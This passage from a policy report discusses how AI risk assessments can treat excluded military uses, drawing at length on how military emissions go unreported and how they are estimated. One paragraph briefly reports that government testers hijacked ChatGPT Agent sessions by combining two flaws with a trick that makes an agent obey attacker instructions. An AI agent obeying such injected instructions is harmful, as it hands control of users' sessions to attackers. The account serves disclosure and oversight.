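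Outsiders therefore know that the filter exists and did well on artificial questions, but not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon without the filter, which is what a risk assessor most needs to find out. The 96% measures how well the filter works, not how dangerous the model is, so it isn't evidence of low nuclear risk.

Results of cyber testing can be disclosed sooner than results about nuclear weapons, because developers can fix the flaws that testers find. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. The centre's staff had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a trick that makes an agent obey an attacker's instructions, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed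 the flaws within one business day and could then safely explain roughly what had gone wrong. No similar fix exists for a warhead design, so results about nuclear weapons may have to stay secret indefinitely.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary of its Mythos Preview test gave the number of attempts as well as successes, and described the test's limits. A tester can publish this much detail and still keep the tasks private, which stops developers from training models on the answers.

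The number of trials is especially important when a test finds nothing. Suppose a summary reports that a model gave no dangerous answers but leaves out how many questions the testers asked. If they asked 100, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, but if they asked 10,000, it is unlikely to exceed 0.03%.

Readers also can't tell whether the testers published only the flattering results. The developer lends the model and may hope to advertise its safety, while the government may want to protect a useful relationship. Testers could reduce this doubt by announcing before the test which questions the summary would answer, and then answering all of them, even if only with "we cannot say".

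Secret testing also creates a problem for a military exclusion. An assessor who excluded everything weapons agencies do might have to ignore the only people qualified to run NNSA's tests.

### Military emissions: what governments report

Climate researchers have lacked full data on military emissions for almost thirty years, and a few have used public data to estimate the total. When governments drafted the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, they exempted their armed forces from full reporting of greenhouse-gas emissions. *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Parkinson and Cottrell, 2022) attributes the exemption to governments' concern that climate rules might restrict military activity. The 2015 Paris Agreement made military reporting voluntary.

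The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes the guidance for national inventories, the tables in which governments list their emissions. It tells governments to put military fuel in a category called "non-specified", which covers fuel for ships, aircraft, road vehicles and living quarters. It keeps emissions from multinational operations under the UN Charter out of national totals, but asks governments to record them separately as a memo item so that the figure stays visible.

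A government can follow the UN's rules for reporting emissions and still reveal very little about its military emissions. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) explains that a government may merge its figures for military fuel with those for civilian transport, and that the UN's guidelines expressly allow some merging to protect military information. No government has to report military emissions in international waters or airspace, and emissions from a foreign base may be missing from the inventories of both the host country and the country that runs the base. According to Military Emissions Gap, a project that tracks this reporting, only 43 mostly industrialised countries and the EU must regularly report any national emissions, which leaves out China, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

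Only 37 of 70 leading nations reported any military data for 2023, according to Parkinson's *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting* (2025). Japan reported none for 2021 or 2022, partly because its constitution does not class its Self-Defence Forces as a military. The missing data therefore did not mean that Japan's ships and aircraft burned no fuel. The United States submitted no inventory in 2025, as Kinney and colleagues note.

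The figures that governments do submit are often too low. Parkinson compared the inventories of five countries for 2021 and 2022 with figures from their own defence ministries, which were 95% higher on average. The difference ranged from 12% for Australia to 254% for Canada, both in 2021. The American inventory left out overseas operations, while the British one left out military bases and army vehicles. These armed forces had measured and published much of the missing data, but not in the tables that climate negotiators use.

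### Military emissions: how researchers estimated the rest

Parkinson and Cottrell began with military bases, where they had usable data for three countries. Bases emitted about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year per member of the armed forces in Britain and Germany, and 12.9 tonnes in the United States. The researchers used these figures to choose a per-person value for each of seven regions and multiplied it by the number of personnel. They then added emissions from aircraft, ships and vehicles, and multiplied the result by 5.8 to include suppliers, such as the factories that make tanks.

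The table follows the calculation for Asia and Oceania, in millions of tonnes.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bases: 9.326 million personnel × 9 tonnes | 84 | 84 |
| Add aircraft, ships and vehicles, at 0.7 or 2.6 times the emissions of bases | 143 | 302 |
| Multiply by 5.8 to include suppliers | 828 | 1,753 |

The published results, 833 and 1,766, differ slightly because of rounding. The method's global estimate is between 1,644 and 3,484 million tonnes, or 3.3% to 7.0% of global emissions in 2019. Parkinson and Cottrell considered the low end unrealistic because so many armed forces depend on equipment that uses a lot of energy, and they chose 5.5% as their best estimate. Armed forces' own fuel and electricity use accounts for only 1.0%, and suppliers account for the rest.

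Parkinson and Cottrell's range is probably too narrow, although they thought it wide enough to cover the likely error in all four inputs. Asia and Oceania contribute about half of the total, and none of the three countries with data on bases is in that region. The 9 tonnes per person is only a midpoint between European and American figures.

The range also varies only the allowance for aircraft, ships and vehicles. The factor of 5.8 comes from a corrected analysis of British military spending, and the two researchers defended it by comparing it with the factors for civilian industries, which are 2.5 for transport companies and 8.7 for manufacturers. Applying these factors to the same fuel and electricity use would give a military share of about 2.5% or 8.7%.

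Later work has not settled the matter. Parkinson suggests multiplying the military emissions in UN inventories by 10 to 14 to approximate a country's full military footprint, but he extrapolated this range from Norway's data, the only data detailed enough. None of these figures includes the effects of fighting. Kinney and colleagues estimate the emissions from three years of full-scale war in Ukraine at 237 million tonnes, including those from forest fires and future rebuilding.

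Climate assessments seem to have made little use of the estimate. Parkinson and Cottrell complained that the IPCC's sixth assessment "barely discusses this sector at all", but their estimate appeared in November 2022, after the IPCC had published the three main volumes, so the next assessment will be a fairer test of whether the IPCC uses it. A guest article for the CCPI, an index that ranks countries' climate performance, says that military data are too scarce or unreliable for such trackers to include.

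Commentators have been less cautious. Rao and Lavania, in *Net-zero was never designed for a world at war*, quote the 5.5% without its range. Chemistry World's *World's militaries urged to account for their outsized carbon footprints* gives 1% to 5%. Some of the difference may come from whether an estimate includes suppliers. Published estimates have not been enough to put military emissions on the diplomatic agenda either. Before the UN climate conference of November 2026, The New Arab's *COP31* said governments were unlikely to discuss war emissions there.

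### What this precedent offers AI assessors

Estimating emissions is easier than estimating AI risk because a litre of fuel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. AI has no similar unit of harm. An assessor could still estimate how widely an army uses a model. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 staff each asked a model ten questions a day and the public version got 1% to 3% of such questions wrong, the army would receive 10,000 to 30,000 wrong answers a day. The assessor might find the number of staff in contracts and official statements, and the error rate in civilian tests. No public source would show how many of the wrong answers officers acted on, so the estimate would measure exposure, not harm.

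The precedent also weakens the claim that governments must keep all military data secret. Parkinson finds no convincing security argument against publishing military emissions, since some armed forces already do and Ukraine has contributed to research on emissions during its war. This reasoning does not apply to all data on military AI, because a targeting system's failure rate reveals much more than total fuel use. But a defence ministry could probably publish the number of staff who use commercial models, or the number of incidents it has investigated, without helping an enemy much.

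Assessors who are not required to exclude military uses could also adopt the memo item. The WIC report already uses statistics on publicly recorded AI incidents. It could list military incidents separately and state that its analysis leaves them out, so that readers would at least know some had been recorded.

### Scenarios and expert judgement

When there is too little data for an estimate, an assessor can ask what would follow from a stated set of assumptions. The IPCC uses scenarios to show how the climate would respond to different choices about energy, population and cooperation. The method makes the causal chain explicit and allows an assessor to explore events that haven't happened. It doesn't show how likely those events are, and people tend to forget the assumptions.

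Scenarios can also have gaps. Rao and Lavania argue that the IPCC's pathways did not model the military sector separately and that the most optimistic one assumes strong international cooperation. They cite a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that used 28 years of data to link military spending, as a share of the economy, to carbon intensity. The study found that warming could not return below 1.5°C by 2100 after an overshoot if that share exceeded 12%. Almost every country spends far less than that, but the study shows that researchers can add a military variable to a civilian model using public data. AI risk assessors could add a crisis multiplier in the same way.

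Structured expert judgement produces numbers where no measurements exist. In a careful version, each expert privately gives a range, reads the others' reasons and then revises, and the organisers publish the spread as well as the average. The UN AI Advisory Body used a simpler form in 2024, when it asked several hundred experts how worried they were about various AI risks, including the use of AI by states in armed conflict. A UN body has already collected opinions, then, on a subject the Panel may not study.

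Surveys of experts preserve disagreement that a consensus text tends to hide. But experts with no access to military records may share a mistaken belief. The answers also depend on who takes part, and the officers who know a system best may be the least free to reply.

### Companion studies and thematic briefs

The last method is to cover the missing subject in a separate report. The IPCC did this with aviation in 1999, when it published a special report at the request of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The report's projections of aviation fuel use included military flights. A separate report can involve different experts and go much deeper than a chapter, but it takes time, and people who read the main report may never read it.

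The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists possible subjects for its own thematic briefs in its July 2026 report:

- the environment
- child safety
- how well governance instruments work
- applications in space, quantum technology, the law and courts, and financial markets

The list omits cyber and biological risk. Leaving out biology is surprising because the same report includes it among its evidence gaps. The list is illustrative, so the Panel could add either subject without asking governments.

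The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises on its website to publish briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", which fits cyber capabilities well, but it does not appear to have published any by November 2026. Briefs could not cover military AI, because the Panel's limit on military topics applies to them too. Governments would need another body to write the companion study, ideally with the same tests and definitions, so that readers could compare it with the Panel's work.

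### One finding under eight methods

Suppose researchers establish that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and a health minister has to decide how quickly hospitals must install patches. The table shows what she would learn if the assessor used each method on its own.

| Method | What the minister would learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the exclusion | Models can find such flaws, and armies' use of the ability matters but is not covered | How much military use adds to the danger for hospitals |
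| Referring readers to another forum | The same finding, and that UN cybersecurity talks deal with how states behave | Whether those talks have produced any evidence |
| Limiting the analysis to certain actors | What a criminal gang could do to a hospital with the model | What a larger, state-backed team could do |
| Reporting capabilities without naming users | How many flaws the model found, in what kinds of software and at what cost | Who is likely to use it against hospitals |
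| Testing in secret and publishing a summary | That government testers confirmed the ability, and perhaps that makers have fixed the flaws | Which products had flaws and how well defended they were |
| Estimating from open sources | A rough range for how many flaws governments keep secret | Whether any of those flaws is in hospital equipment |
| Using scenarios or expert judgement | How many hospitals would be exposed if a government kept one flaw secret for a year, and how likely experts think that is | Whether it is happening now |
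| Commissioning a companion study or brief | A detailed account of the flaws, the patches and the civilian sectors at risk, some months later | Anything about armies, if the same mandate binds the study |

For this decision, the capability report is the most useful on its own. If a model can cheaply find flaws in the kinds of software hospitals run, the minister has reason to shorten the deadline, whoever the attacker is. She would learn much less from a declaration or a referral, although either would at least show her that the assessment was incomplete.

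The estimate would matter more if she were deciding whether hospitals should also prepare for attacks that no patch can stop, but the data available for it are poor. The US National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that passed through its internal review, which suggests that it kept up to 9% secret. That figure covers one agency before AI could find flaws on its own, and outsiders can't check it. It would be more honest to use a scenario, which would present the share of flaws that governments keep secret as an assumption.

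An assessor can combine methods. Two pages would be enough for a capability result, a scenario for flaws that governments keep secret, and a clear statement of what the assessor did not study.

### Wording that prevents false reassurance

When governments have no number to enter in a climate inventory table, the UN's guidelines tell them to enter a short code, such as "not occurring", "not estimated", "included elsewhere" or "confidential". This keeps readers from mistaking a missing number for zero. AI assessors could label each omitted subject in the same way. They would mark military uses "not assessed" to distinguish them from risks that were assessed and found to be low. They should use "assessed elsewhere" only if they give the title of that assessment.

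A scope clause for the UN Panel could then read:

> This report does not assess AI used for military purposes, because General Assembly resolution 79/325 limits the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel has formed no view on how large the risks of military AI are, and their absence from this report does not mean they are small. The Panel knows of no regular international scientific review of them. Its findings on cyberattacks and essential services mostly describe peacetime conditions, and the risks to civilians may be higher during armed conflict.

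The clause belongs in the executive summary, with a short reminder beside any ranking of risks, since many officials read only those parts. The WIC report chose its limit, so it would need a different first sentence that explains the choice.

Some governments might object to the last sentence as a comment on war. If so, the Panel could write that its findings may not hold in a severe crisis of any kind, which would keep most of the meaning. It should resist removing the second sentence, because the rest of the clause explains the omission without telling readers how to interpret it. The Panel should check the third sentence before each edition, since UNIDIR or another body may begin to publish such a review.
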